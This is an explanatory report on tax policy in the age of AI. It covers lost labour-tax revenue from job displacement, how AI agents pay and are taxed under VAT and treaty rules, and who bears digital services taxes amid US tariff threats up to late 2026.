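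The US federal government depends more on taxes on work. Global Government Forum's *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank* (2026) puts individual income tax at about 49 per cent of federal revenue and payroll taxes at about 36. Labour supplies three-quarters of federal revenue, so roughly four-fifths of the income tax must come from work. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects corporate tax to raise $404 billion in 2026, Bloomberg Government reports, less than a quarter of what payroll taxes will bring in.

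### Whether the tax system favours software over staff

Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) summarises a paper by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. They put the effective tax rate on American labour above 28.5 per cent and the rate on equipment and software at about 5 per cent. They estimate that the best rates would be 9 per cent for labour and 22 per cent for capital, and that removing the bias towards automation would raise employment by 6.5 per cent.

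The gap is still wide. A 2025 law again lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of most equipment and software, after that deduction had shrunk in stages since 2023. Under the law, the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the marginal effective tax rate at 3.3 per cent for corporate equipment and 1.8 per cent for software. These rates are shares of the pre-tax return on an investment that only just breaks even. If investors need 5 per cent after tax, software has to earn 5.09 per cent before tax and a commercial building 6.42 per cent. For software that a company buys entirely with borrowed money, the rate is minus 23.3 per cent, which is a subsidy, because the company can deduct the interest too.

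Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, rejects the comparison. Firms deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so he thinks letting them deduct machines the same way treats the two equally. The remaining difference is the employer's payroll tax, and economists generally think workers bear most of it through lower pay. He also cites a US Treasury estimate that the average federal tax rate on labour is only 17 per cent.

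Michel's point about deductions holds for an AI subscription. A firm deducts it just as it deducts a salary, so corporate tax gives the firm no reason to prefer either. But his argument concerns what firms choose, while a finance ministry worries about lost revenue. The government stops receiving payroll tax when the job disappears, regardless of who bears the tax.

### A job replaced by a subscription

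Suppose an employee costs a firm 60,000 euros a year, including the employer's social contributions, and the state takes about 35 per cent of that, or 21,000 euros. *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports an OECD average of 35.1 per cent for a single worker on an average wage in 2025. If the firm replaces the employee with an AI subscription that costs 6,000 euros before VAT, from a supplier that pays no tax in the country, the firm saves 54,000 euros.

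**Profit kept at home.** If the firm keeps the saving as profit, it pays about 11,400 euros in corporate tax at 21.2 per cent, the average statutory rate that Regfollower reports from OECD statistics. That leaves the state 9,600 euros worse off. If the firm pays the other 42,600 euros to local shareholders who owe 25 per cent on dividends, the state collects another 10,600 euros and ends up slightly ahead. It collects less if the shareholders are pension funds or live abroad.

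**Profit booked abroad.** The firm may belong to a group whose foreign subsidiary owns the software and charges the firm 54,000 euros a year to use it. If the tax office accepts the charge, the firm has no extra profit and the state loses all 21,000 euros. A large group would still owe the 15 per cent minimum tax, up to 8,100 euros, but other governments would usually have the first claim to it.

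**Lower prices.** If competition forces the firm to cut its prices by 54,000 euros, it makes no extra profit to tax. Households that buy from it save 64,800 euros, including VAT at 20 per cent. The VAT on the firm's sales falls by 10,800 euros, but the state gets this back if the households spend the saving on other taxed goods. The sellers of those goods may also hire people, which is the main way that falling prices create work elsewhere.

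**Customers do the work themselves.** Suppose households bought the employee's work as a service for 60,000 euros plus 12,000 of VAT. They now use a free chatbot instead, so they keep the 72,000 and the firm needs neither the employee nor the subscription. The state loses 21,000 euros of tax on the job. It recovers the 12,000 of VAT only if households spend the money on taxed goods.

| Where the saving goes | New profit tax at home | Loss to the state | Extra loss if households save the money |
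|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at home, not paid out | 11,400 | 9,600 | None |
| Profit abroad | 0 | 21,000 | None |
| Lower prices | 0 | 21,000 | 10,800 |
| Free chatbot | 0 | 21,000 | 12,000 |

The table leaves out unemployment benefit and the VAT on the former employee's own spending. The VAT would be at most 6,500 euros on take-home pay of 39,000. Both make the state's loss larger until the person finds work. The table also leaves out any new job the person finds, which can matter more than anything in it. If the firm keeps its profit at home, the state breaks even once the new job costs its employer about 27,300 euros, less than half the cost of the old one. In the other three cases, the state breaks even only if the new job pays as much as the old one.

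### Whether firms are replacing workers

The strongest signs that AI is replacing workers are among young people. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, though their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. In October the Banque de France, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it could not detect a fall in total headcount.

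Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-market research group, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from hiring that never happened, and they name AI only as a possible cause.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), which suggests another cause. The Tax Foundation makes a similar case for the United States, citing an unemployment rate of 4.4 per cent and 83.7 per cent of people of prime working age in the labour force. Neither figure would change if a graduate took a worse job, which would also yield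 less tax.

If each of the 1.5 million missing American jobs would have cost an employer $100,000 a year and yielded 30 per cent of that in tax, the lost revenue would be $45 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of this year's federal payroll tax receipts. The true loss from AI must be smaller, because many of the people who would have held those jobs have other work and AI is at most one of the causes.

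### Measured revenue and projected revenue

Tax receipts do not yet show a loss. Tax revenue in OECD countries reached a record average of 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, and the OECD (2025) attributes the rise to taxes on labour. Social contributions grew faster than GDP in 26 of the 36 countries with data, and personal income tax did in 28. Part of this growth came from higher tax rates, so it does not prove that the wage base was growing. The data also ends before most firms had AI agents that could do a day's work.

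Income tax revenue has been shifting slowly from employees' pay towards capital, a change that began long before chatbots. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax that came from employees' pay fell in 19 of the 29 countries that can measure it, while the share from capital usually rose. Tax on employees' pay still grew as a percentage of GDP in 18 of the 29.

Estimates differ on whether labour's share of American income has fallen. Acemoglu and his co-authors report a drop from 63.6 per cent in 1980 to 56.6 per cent in 2017 for nonfarm businesses. Michel, who measures income after taxes and depreciation (the wearing-out of equipment), finds the share near its long-run average of 69 per cent. Software and computers wear out quickly, so much of the gross income that seems to go to capital only replaces old equipment.

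ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) estimates how far labour's share would have to drop before US tax revenue fell. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours technology-led growth, starts from a labour share of 57 per cent and annual revenue of $4.7 trillion, which normal growth would raise to $4.9 trillion a year later. To keep revenue from rising, labour's share would have to fall to about 52 per cent in that single year and to about 21 per cent by the tenth year.

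ITIF's test is easy for a government to pass because it compares revenue with the dollar amount in the first year, though the growth rate seems to include inflation, and pensions and salaries rise with prices. A permanent fall from 57 to 52 per cent costs the government about $245 billion in the first year, or 5 per cent of revenue, compared with what it would otherwise have collected. But ITIF subtracts the lost tax on wages without adding any tax on the profits that replace them, so this figure is too high for a country that keeps those profits at home.

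*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how AI would affect US federal debt over 30 years if Congress changed nothing. It doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. The CBO expects debt to rise from 101 to 175 per cent of GDP without the extra growth from AI.

| Extra productivity growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the CBO's path |
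|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to present income | Lower by 39 per cent of GDP |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, as wages and profits | Lower by 49 per cent of GDP |
| 1 point, with 6 per cent fewer workers | The richest fifth, as profits only | Lower by 49 per cent of GDP |
| 1 point, with 6 per cent fewer workers | The richest fifth, as wages and profits | Lower by 94 per cent of GDP |

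The economy grows equally fast in the last two rows, but debt differs by 45 per cent of GDP because the tax rates differ. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 per cent on their income, while the three economists assume a rate of 15 per cent on AI profits. To get that rate, they average 10 per cent on new investments that only break even and 28 per cent on existing assets and unusually high returns, which gives 19 per cent, and then subtract 4 percentage points for evasion.

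AI improves the budget in every row, which seems to contradict the replaced-job example, but there are two reasons to be careful. In the first row, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. That would require Congress to let pensions and public services lag behind everyone else's income for three decades. The model also leaves out the tax lost when existing wages turn into profits, because displaced workers may be low-paid and owe little income tax. But low-paid workers still owe payroll tax, which in the United States adds roughly 15 per cent to the cost of employing them.

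Forecasts over shorter periods show smaller gains. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate AI could take $2.2 trillion off US deficits by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of this. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper that also looks ten years ahead, finds that the growth rate matters far more than any other assumption. Its model includes effects that others omit, such as people living longer and higher defence spending. Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget?* forecasts only a marginal improvement, because an ageing population drives most of the debt.

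The most pessimistic projection comes from Windfall Trust, the group that proposed a higher minimum tax on multinationals. In its worst case, reported by Bloomberg Government, displaced labour cuts tax revenue in developed countries by 15 per cent. Much of the difference between these projections comes from the growth rates they assume. Any loss so far has been too small to detect.

### How AI agents pay

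An agent that buys something for its user can pay in several ways. Card companies have adapted their networks for this. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, the agent receives a stand-in card number that works only within limits the user has approved, and the shop is paid much as it would be for any online order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, adds a signed record of what the user authorised, which helps resolve later disputes over who ordered the goods.

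Card payments suit larger purchases, such as a pair of shoes, better than very small ones, such as a single page of data. If each payment carries a fixed fee of 30 cents, a seller loses money on anything priced at 1 cent. In 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, introduced a protocol called x402 for such small sales. An agent requests a page or a calculation from a server, which replies with a price, using a web code for "payment required" that had gone almost unused for decades. The agent signs a transfer in a stablecoin, a digital coin designed to stay worth one dollar, and repeats the request. The server checks the transfer and sends the data.

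The third way is credit inside one platform. A company buys a block of credits from an AI or cloud provider, and its agents use the credits to call models, search tools and databases. The only sale an outsider can see is the purchase of the block.

Counts of agent payments are hard to interpret. A public blockchain records every stablecoin transfer, but not whether an agent or a person sent it, and developers can pass the same coin back and forth between their own accounts to test a system. Card networks can identify payments made with an agent's credentials, but credits appear only in the provider's revenue, mixed with everything else. Many transfers can also add up to very little money. For example, ten million calls at a tenth of a cent each total $10,000.

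### Which agent exchanges leave a price

| Exchange | Is there a price? | Main tax at risk |
|---|---|---|
| An agent buys goods with its user's card | Yes | None beyond the usual |
| One firm's agent pays another firm's for data | Yes | None, if both firms report the sale |
| Two firms' agents swap data or access | No | VAT, if either firm makes exempt sales |
| A firm's agents work for one another | No | Tax on the wages or purchases they replace |
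| A household's free agent does a task | No | VAT and income tax on the service it replaces |

Swaps between ordinary firms reduce tax revenue less than they seem to. Suppose a travel company's agent gives a hotel chain's agent information about what customers are searching for, and gets early access to room prices in return. Each side's contribution is worth 1,000 euros a month. If the firms had charged each other, each would have charged 200 euros of VAT and reclaimed the 200 it paid. Each would also have had 1,000 euros of extra income and 1,000 of extra costs, so the state would have collected no additional tax.

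If a bank takes the hotel chain's place, the state loses tax revenue. The bank can't reclaim most of its VAT, so swapping saves it 200 euros in tax that it would have paid on an invoice. A cross-border swap can also move profit from one country to another, because neither side records what it gave up.

Work that agents do inside a company has a similar effect on a larger scale. When a firm's agents draft and check its contracts, its law firm loses the fee, as the accountants did in the earlier example. If the agents belong to companies in the same group but in different countries, tax law does require an arm's-length price.

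### Who the seller is

Software can't owe tax. The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. If a company's AI agent sells data, the company has made the sale, even if no employee knew of it.

The business that provides an agent to others is harder to classify. Suppose an assistant arranges a cleaner for a household for 100 euros, and its provider adds a commission of 10 euros. If the provider only introduces the two, it owes 2 euros of VAT on its commission at a rate of 20 per cent, and a cleaner too small to register for VAT owes none. If the provider buys the cleaning in its own name and resells it, the household sees the same chat window, but EU law treats the provider as the supplier, and it owes 22 euros on the whole 110.

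### Where the sale takes place

EU rules tax an automated service in the country where the consumer lives, but often tax a service performed by a person where the supplier is based. For example, a French household generally pays Spanish VAT on advice from an accountant in Spain, but if it buys the advice from an AI system in Spain instead, it pays French VAT.

The seller must know where the customer lives. For electronic services, EU rules normally require two matching pieces of evidence, such as a billing address, the location of the bank account or the device's IP address. An agent's requests may come from a data centre in Ireland wherever its user lives, and a stablecoin account has no billing address. The protocol could require the agent to state its user's country and any VAT number, but a tax office would want a way to check them.

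### Whether an agent or a server is a permanent establishment

Under the OECD's commentary on its model treaty, a website can't be a place of business because it is only software and data. The server that runs it can be one, even without staff, if the company owns or leases the server and carries out an essential part of its business there. A company that only pays a cloud provider to host its agent normally has no permanent establishment in the provider's country. An AI developer with its own data centre may have one, though the host country might be able to tax only a modest profit from running the machines.

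A foreign company can also have a permanent establishment in a country through a person who regularly concludes contracts for it there. Treaties define a person as an individual, a company or another body of persons, and an AI agent is none of these. If a foreign manufacturer replaces its sales representative in Portugal with an AI agent that negotiates the same contracts, Portugal can lose both the tax on the representative's salary and the right to tax the profit on those sales.

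The UN's draft protocol on cross-border services would partly close this gap, because it would let a country tax automated services even when the provider has no physical presence there. It would do less in the manufacturer's case, because the manufacturer's agent sells goods.

### Whether platforms must collect the tax

Governments would rather collect tax from a few platforms than from thousands of sellers. When an app store sells an electronic service, EU rules presume that the store is the supplier and owes the VAT. The store can't rebut this presumption if it authorises the charge or delivery, or sets the general terms. The presumption fits a marketplace where agents buy tools from many developers with one company's credits. An open protocol such as x402 has no store operator to tax, and EU rules exclude businesses that only process payments, so the developer who sells the tool owes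 the tax and may not know it.

The EU's 2025 reform, VAT in the Digital Age, extends platforms' duty to collect VAT to short-term lets and passenger transport, and this becomes mandatory in 2030. An AI assistant that books a room could fall under the rule, depending on whether it runs the sale or sends the traveller's request to another site. A similar question arises in the US, where most states with a sales tax require marketplaces to collect it for their sellers. A chatbot with its own checkout looks more like a marketplace than one that types the user's card number into a shop's website.

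### How to value a swap between agents

If two agents swap access, EU courts would look at what each side was willing to spend to get the other's contribution, as they did for the mail-order gifts in *Empire Stores*. The agents' logs make the quantities easy to establish, though not the amount each side was willing to spend. They can show, for example, that one agent made 400,000 calls to a database and the other made 50,000 calls to a forecasting tool. If the database owner also sells calls at 0.2 cents each, the 400,000 calls have a list price of 800 euros.

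If neither service is for sale, the logs contain quantities but no prices, and the number of calls is as poor a guide to value as the number of tokens. A European tax office then has to fall back on dividing up costs, as in Italy's claim against Meta, and an American one has to estimate a fair market value.

### Why agents might create more prices

AI agents could also lead sites to charge for things that are now free. Much of the web is free because collecting a cent from a reader costs more than a cent, so sites sell advertisements instead. Agents don't look at advertisements, but they can make payments that small. In 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets a site charge AI companies each time their software reads a page.

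Suppose a news site loses 100,000 euros of advertising because AI agents now read its articles for their users. If it charges the agents 1 cent a visit, ten million visits replace the lost revenue. The charge turns a zero-price exchange into an ordinary sale with an amount, a date and a payer. If households pay for the visits, the state can collect up to 20,000 euros of VAT at 20 per cent. If an AI company pays, it reclaims the VAT, and the state collects tax later only if the company charges its own users.

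Agents also keep better records than people, who often lose receipts, so a tax office could ask for a log of every purchase. From July 2030 the EU will require electronic invoices and digital reporting for sales between businesses in different member states. Software can produce both at almost no cost.

But agents also make it easier to do without prices. Barter is rare among people partly because each side has to find someone who wants what it offers, and software can search thousands of possible partners in seconds. Agents also make it cheaper for a firm to do a task itself than to buy it. Prices therefore seem most likely to spread in sales between firms, where businesses reclaim the VAT anyway. They are less likely to appear when a family uses a free agent to prepare its tax return, because nobody pays for any of the steps, though the log may record them all.

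## Who bears digital taxes, and whether one country can levy them alone

A government that taxes a platform's revenue usually wants the platform's owners to pay, and most owners of the largest platforms live abroad. If local shoppers pay instead, the tax works like a small addition to VAT. If foreign shareholders pay, the tax moves money from their country to the one that levies it, and their government has more reason to retaliate.

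### One commission, four outcomes

The marketplace in the earlier lamp example owes 30 pence of British digital services tax (DST), 2 per cent of its £15 commission. The table shows what can happen next, leaving out VAT and any lost sales.

| Response to the tax | Price of the lamp | Seller keeps | Marketplace keeps after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | £100.00 | £85.00 | £15.00 |
| Marketplace absorbs it | £100.00 | £85.00 | £14.70 |
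| Marketplace raises its commission by 2 per cent | £100.00 | £84.70 | £14.99 |
| Seller also raises the price | £100.35 | £85.00 | £15.05 |

In the last row the buyer pays 35 pence more, although the tax is 31 pence, because the commission is a percentage of the price and rises with it. A seller who competes with high-street shops may not be able to raise the price that much, and the third row would then apply.

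Advertising works the same way, with one more step. If a search company adds a 3 per cent surcharge to a hotel's advertisements, the hotel can absorb it or raise its room rates. The theoretical paper *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (2023) predicts that advertisers recover higher advertising costs mainly by raising their prices outside the platform. A guest who books by telephone would then help pay for the hotel's advertisements without having seen them.

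Whether the platform raises its price depends partly on its costs. Suppose each sale costs the platform c and the tax rate is t. At a price p, it keeps (1 − t)p − c per sale, so it sets its price as if there were no tax and each sale cost c/(1 − t). For a delivery that costs 10 euros, a 3 per cent tax has the same effect on the price as a rise in cost to 10.31 euros, so the price rises a little. Showing an extra advertisement costs almost nothing. If c is zero, the most profitable price is the same with or without the tax, so the platform leaves its price unchanged and bears the whole tax. EconoFact's *The US*, an explainer on the transatlantic dispute, mentions these low costs as a reason why DSTs might not fall on consumers as other sales taxes do.

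### When the price is zero

A platform that charges its users nothing has no price to which it can add a 3 per cent tax. It can shift the burden to them only by showing more advertisements, spending less on the service, starting to charge or leaving the country.

Suppose a free account earns 5 euros a year from advertising and costs 3 euros to run. A 3 per cent tax on revenue takes 15 cents and leaves a profit of 1.85 euros. The company has little reason to change anything, because it already shows about as many advertisements as its users will put up with. A fixed charge of 3 euros per user, like some of the token taxes, would turn the profit into a loss of 1 euro. To break even, the company would need 20 per cent more advertising revenue from each user.

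Companies sometimes withdraw a service rather than pay a new charge. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. The law, though not a tax, put a charge on something Meta had been getting for nothing.

### What happened to Amazon's fees

Amazon gives the clearest evidence because it publishes its fees. In August 2019 it told sellers in France that the new tax would raise their commissions by 3 per cent from October, so a commission of 15 per cent would become 15.45 per cent (Tax Notes, 2019). In the UK, Amazon said it had absorbed the tax while Parliament was debating it. From September 2020 it raised its charges for commissions, storage and delivery by 2 per cent, according to ChannelX's *2% Amazon Fee Increase as they pass Digital Services Tax* (2020). It was still passing the tax on to sellers in early 2026, according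 to ChannelX (2026).

An announcement reflects what a company wants its customers to believe about a fee, so it doesn't show what the fee would have been without the tax. SOMO (2023), a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, found that Amazon kept raising its delivery and storage prices between 2017 and 2023 in the UK, France, Italy and Spain, and also in Germany, which has no digital services tax.

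*Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026) concludes that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the full amount of the tax, and that sellers largely passed the increase on to consumers. The paper's first version (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) put the average rise in fees at about half the tax. Both versions state that large digital firms bear only a small part of the burden. The later estimate supports that conclusion better, since under the earlier one Amazon would seem to have absorbed about half the tax.

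Amazon is also an unusual case. It bears costs on each parcel, so theory predicts it will pass on more of the tax than a search engine would. It also competes with the sellers on its site. The British tax doesn't cover goods that Amazon sells from its own stock, so a fee rise that lifts other sellers' prices may send some buyers to Amazon's own listings. The two economists think the tax may still make large platforms less competitive against ordinary shops.

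Companies can take time to pass a tax on to customers. *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024) studies a 5 per cent tax on online sports betting, which bookmakers could pass on by offering worse odds. Customers bore about 70 per cent of the tax by the end of the first year and around 80 per cent after that, as bookmakers found less visible ways to charge them. A study of only the first few months would have underestimated the customers' share.

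### Forecasts and surcharges

The most quoted figures on who bears France's digital tax come from an impact assessment that Deloitte's French law firm prepared in 2019, before the tax had raised anything. The client was CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies. The Tax Foundation reports that the assessment forecast consumers would bear 55 of every 100 euros of tax, online vendors 40 and digital companies 5. Applied to the 680 million euros that France collected in 2023, that would be 374 million from consumers, 272 million from vendors and 34 million from the companies. This split follows from the model's assumptions, so it can't confirm who actually bore the tax.

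Google and Apple also passed on the UK's 2 per cent digital services tax, according to another Tax Foundation paper, and Google adds a charge to advertisers' bills based on where people see the advertisements. Michel, in *Foreign Digital Services Taxes Are Bad, but the Alternatives Are Worse*, notes that Google's surcharges closely match the tax rates. He thinks owners and consumers share the cost, but that evidence increasingly suggests consumers in the taxing country bear most of it.

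The surcharges are weaker evidence than they look, because Google sells most of its advertising by auction. A hotel that values a click at 1 euro will bid up to 1 euro without a surcharge, but no more than 97 cents with a surcharge of 3 per cent. If its rivals lower their bids in the same way, Google collects 1 euro including the surcharge, pays 3 cents in tax and keeps 97. Google then bears the whole tax, even though the invoice shows the advertiser paying it. To find out who bears the tax, economists would have to compare the total cost of a click, including any surcharge, in taxed and untaxed countries.

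### What trade figures add

Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) find in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an IMF working paper, that countries import fewer digital services after they adopt a digital services tax (DST). They interpret this as a sign that consumers or business customers are paying the tax. If platforms absorbed it, their customers would have no reason to buy less.

*The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* (Mitikj and Stojkoski, 2026) shows that the estimated effect of a digital services tax (DST) on trade depends heavily on the comparison used. The paper draws on estimates of trade in 31 kinds of digital product among 189 countries from 2016 to 2024. Across countries, each extra percentage point of DST is associated with about 16 per cent less trade. When each country is compared with itself over time, the lasting effect is close to zero. Imports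 fall by 8 to 10 per cent shortly after a country adopts the tax, but recover two years later.

Even the temporary fall is large for a tax of about 3 per cent. If buyers paid all of the tax, they would have to cut their purchases by roughly three times the price rise, in percentage terms, to produce this drop. Some of the drop may come from companies changing how they bill or record sales. The trade data is partly modelled from company revenue and contains no prices, so it can't show who bears the tax.

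There is fairly good evidence that buyers and sellers bear most of the tax on marketplaces, but who bears the tax on advertising is still an open question. None of these studies measures whether free users saw more advertisements or got a worse service.

### Tariffs announced and never collected

American officials see DSTs as discriminatory because the size thresholds catch mostly American companies. They have opposed these taxes mainly through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government investigate foreign practices it considers unfair to American business and respond with tariffs.

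The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened a Section 301 case against France in July 2019. A year later it announced a 25 per cent tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics, but suspended the tariff before it took effect. If trade had not changed, the tariff would have raised about $325 million a year, close to what the French tax was raising at the time. In June 2021 USTR announced similar tariffs on goods from Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK and suspended them the same day. That autumn the European countries promised to drop their taxes once Pillar One took effect, and the United States ended the tariff actions. The European countries have kept their taxes because Pillar One never took effect.

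Congress tried another route in 2025 with Section 899, a provision in that year's tax bill that would have raised US tax on investors and companies from countries with taxes Congress considered unfair, including digital services taxes (DSTs). The Treasury asked Congress to drop it that June, after the G7 agreed to accommodate the American minimum tax. The G7 deal did not require any country to give up its DST.

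### Who gave way

Canada's 3 per cent tax became law in 2024, and the first payments, covering revenue since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced it would repeal it. India ended its 2 per cent levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024 and its 6 per cent levy on online advertising in April 2025. New Zealand withdrew a digital services tax bill in May 2025. Turkey has kept its tax but is cutting the rate in steps.

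These concessions did little to protect Canada and India from US tariffs. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 per cent and its tariff on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, for reasons unrelated to digital taxes.

The United States has also used trade agreements to prevent new digital services taxes. In agreements signed in October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia promised not to adopt any that discriminate against American companies.

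### The threats of 2026

On 15 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital services tax. On 26 June he threatened a "100% TARIFF on any and all Goods" from any country that taxed American companies' digital services, according to *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (Xinhua, 2026). He wrote that the tariff would override existing trade deals and apply at once "if they proceed". *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reports that this second threat came a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States, and that the Commission did not back down.

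Trump's wording on 26 June mainly targeted countries about to adopt a tax, whereas the wine threat concerned a tax France had collected since 2019. The scale had also changed. The 2020 tariff roughly matched French receipts from the tax, but the United States imported about $60 billion of goods from France in 2024, about 80 times what the tax raises.

The president probably could not carry out the threat immediately. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not use emergency powers to set his "reciprocal" tariffs. A second law, Section 122, allows tariffs of at most 15 per cent for 150 days. Section 301 sets no ceiling on the rate but requires an investigation first. USTR made findings against France, the UK and several others between 2019 and 2021, so it has some groundwork for those countries, but it would have to start from the beginning with Poland or Belgium.

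By early December 2026 the United States had apparently not imposed a tariff on any country because of a DST, though it had imposed or planned many for other stated reasons. On 24 July, tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent took effect on goods from dozens of countries, officially over forced labour, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In November, the USTR ruled against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026), and *U.S. Targets China, EU with New Tariffs Citing Overcapacity* (Bramwell, 2026) lists the EU among the targets. That action exposes Germany, which has no DST, as well as France, which has one. The stated reasons may not be the only ones, but a government that repealed its digital tax could not count on escaping either set of tariffs.

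### Who kept or planned a tax

| Place | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Still collects its 2 per cent tax |
| France | Still collects its 3 per cent tax |
| Poland | Government draft of a 3 per cent tax, planned for January 2027 |
| Belgium | Bill for a 3 per cent tax, submitted to parliament in June |
| European Union | 3 per cent levy in the budget proposal, with no agreement yet |

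Poland published its draft digital tax on 31 July and opened a 60-day consultation, according to KPMG's *Poland* (2026). The government and parliament must still approve it, and Notes from Poland's *Polish government moves forward with proposed digital tax on big tech firms* (2026) reports that President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Trump, could veto it. Nawrocki has since come out against the tax, according to Interia Biznes' *Wicepremier uderza w Karola Nawrockiego* (2026), and the governing coalition lacks the votes to override him. On 27 November Prime Minister Donald Tusk said he wanted the tax at EU level, according to Money.pl's *Tusk chce podatku dla cyfrowych gigantów. Wskazuje na jedną przeszkodę* (2026).

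An EU-wide levy would make it harder for Washington to defeat the tax by threatening one country's exports, since a threat to French wine puts no pressure on German carmakers. But it would also expose exporters in every member state to retaliation, including those in countries that gain little from the tax, and any one of those countries can block it. In the budget talks, the levy replaced a disputed tax on companies, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). The budget summit ended without a deal, according to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026).

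### Whether threats work

Retaliation may deter countries from adopting or keeping DSTs. Canada gave up its tax a day before the first payment, New Zealand never adopted one, and no count includes the governments that quietly decided against one. But the tax scholar Mindy Herzfeld, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Herzfeld* (2026), observes that most countries with DSTs have kept them and still collect the money, and that Trump's past warnings proved empty, which suggests that retaliation mostly fails.

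So far, US threats have worked best against taxes that were not yet raising money and against countries that depend heavily on American buyers. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while France sends less than a tenth. India is an exception on the first point, because its advertising levy was already nine years old.

A government threatened with a tariff over its digital tax has to guess how likely the tariff is. Suppose the tax raises 100 million euros a year and a 100 per cent tariff would cost the country's exporters 2 billion. The tax is worth keeping only if the chance of the tariff is below 5 per cent. Each threat that isn't carried out makes a government more willing to risk the next one. But exporters would bear the loss while others gain from the revenue, so they may object long before the chance reaches 5 per cent.

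Countries can now also tax digital imports through customs duties. From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads, but the agreement lapsed in March 2026. Mitikj and Stojkoski estimate that replacing DSTs with duties like those on comparable physical goods would have raised $4.3 billion in 2024, against $2.7 billion from the DSTs. No government has tried this. A duty falls only on imports, so it would be easier to call discriminatory than a DST, which also applies to large domestic companies.

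### Taxes on AI services

The largest sellers of AI services outside China are American, and Washington's objections already go well beyond DSTs. In July 2026 American lawmakers asked for a Section 301 case against the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Later that month, after the Commission fined Google 890 million euros, Trump announced an investigation of the EU over its fines on American technology companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). If fines under a competition law provoke an investigation, a European tax on chatbot revenue with a threshold that only a few American companies cross would probably provoke one too.

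The design of a tax could lower the risk of US retaliation. VAT applies at the same rate to a French chatbot and an American one, and Hebous and colleagues favour it over digital services taxes as the least distorting way to tax digital services. Trump has complained about European VAT too, but it raises so much money that no government is likely to trade it away. Italy's VAT claim on free accounts would be harder to defend as neutral, because its first three targets were all American. A token tax would be easier to defend if the United States had one, as it would under Casar's bill.

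An AI tax might also fall on customers more than a tax on search advertising does. Every answer uses computing power. If an answer costs 8 cents to produce and sells for 10, a 3 per cent tax on revenue acts like a rise in that cost to about 8.25 cents. Competition would push AI companies to pass the increase on, since none has much profit to absorb it. Businesses would pay more per token, while free users would be more likely to get a lower daily limit.
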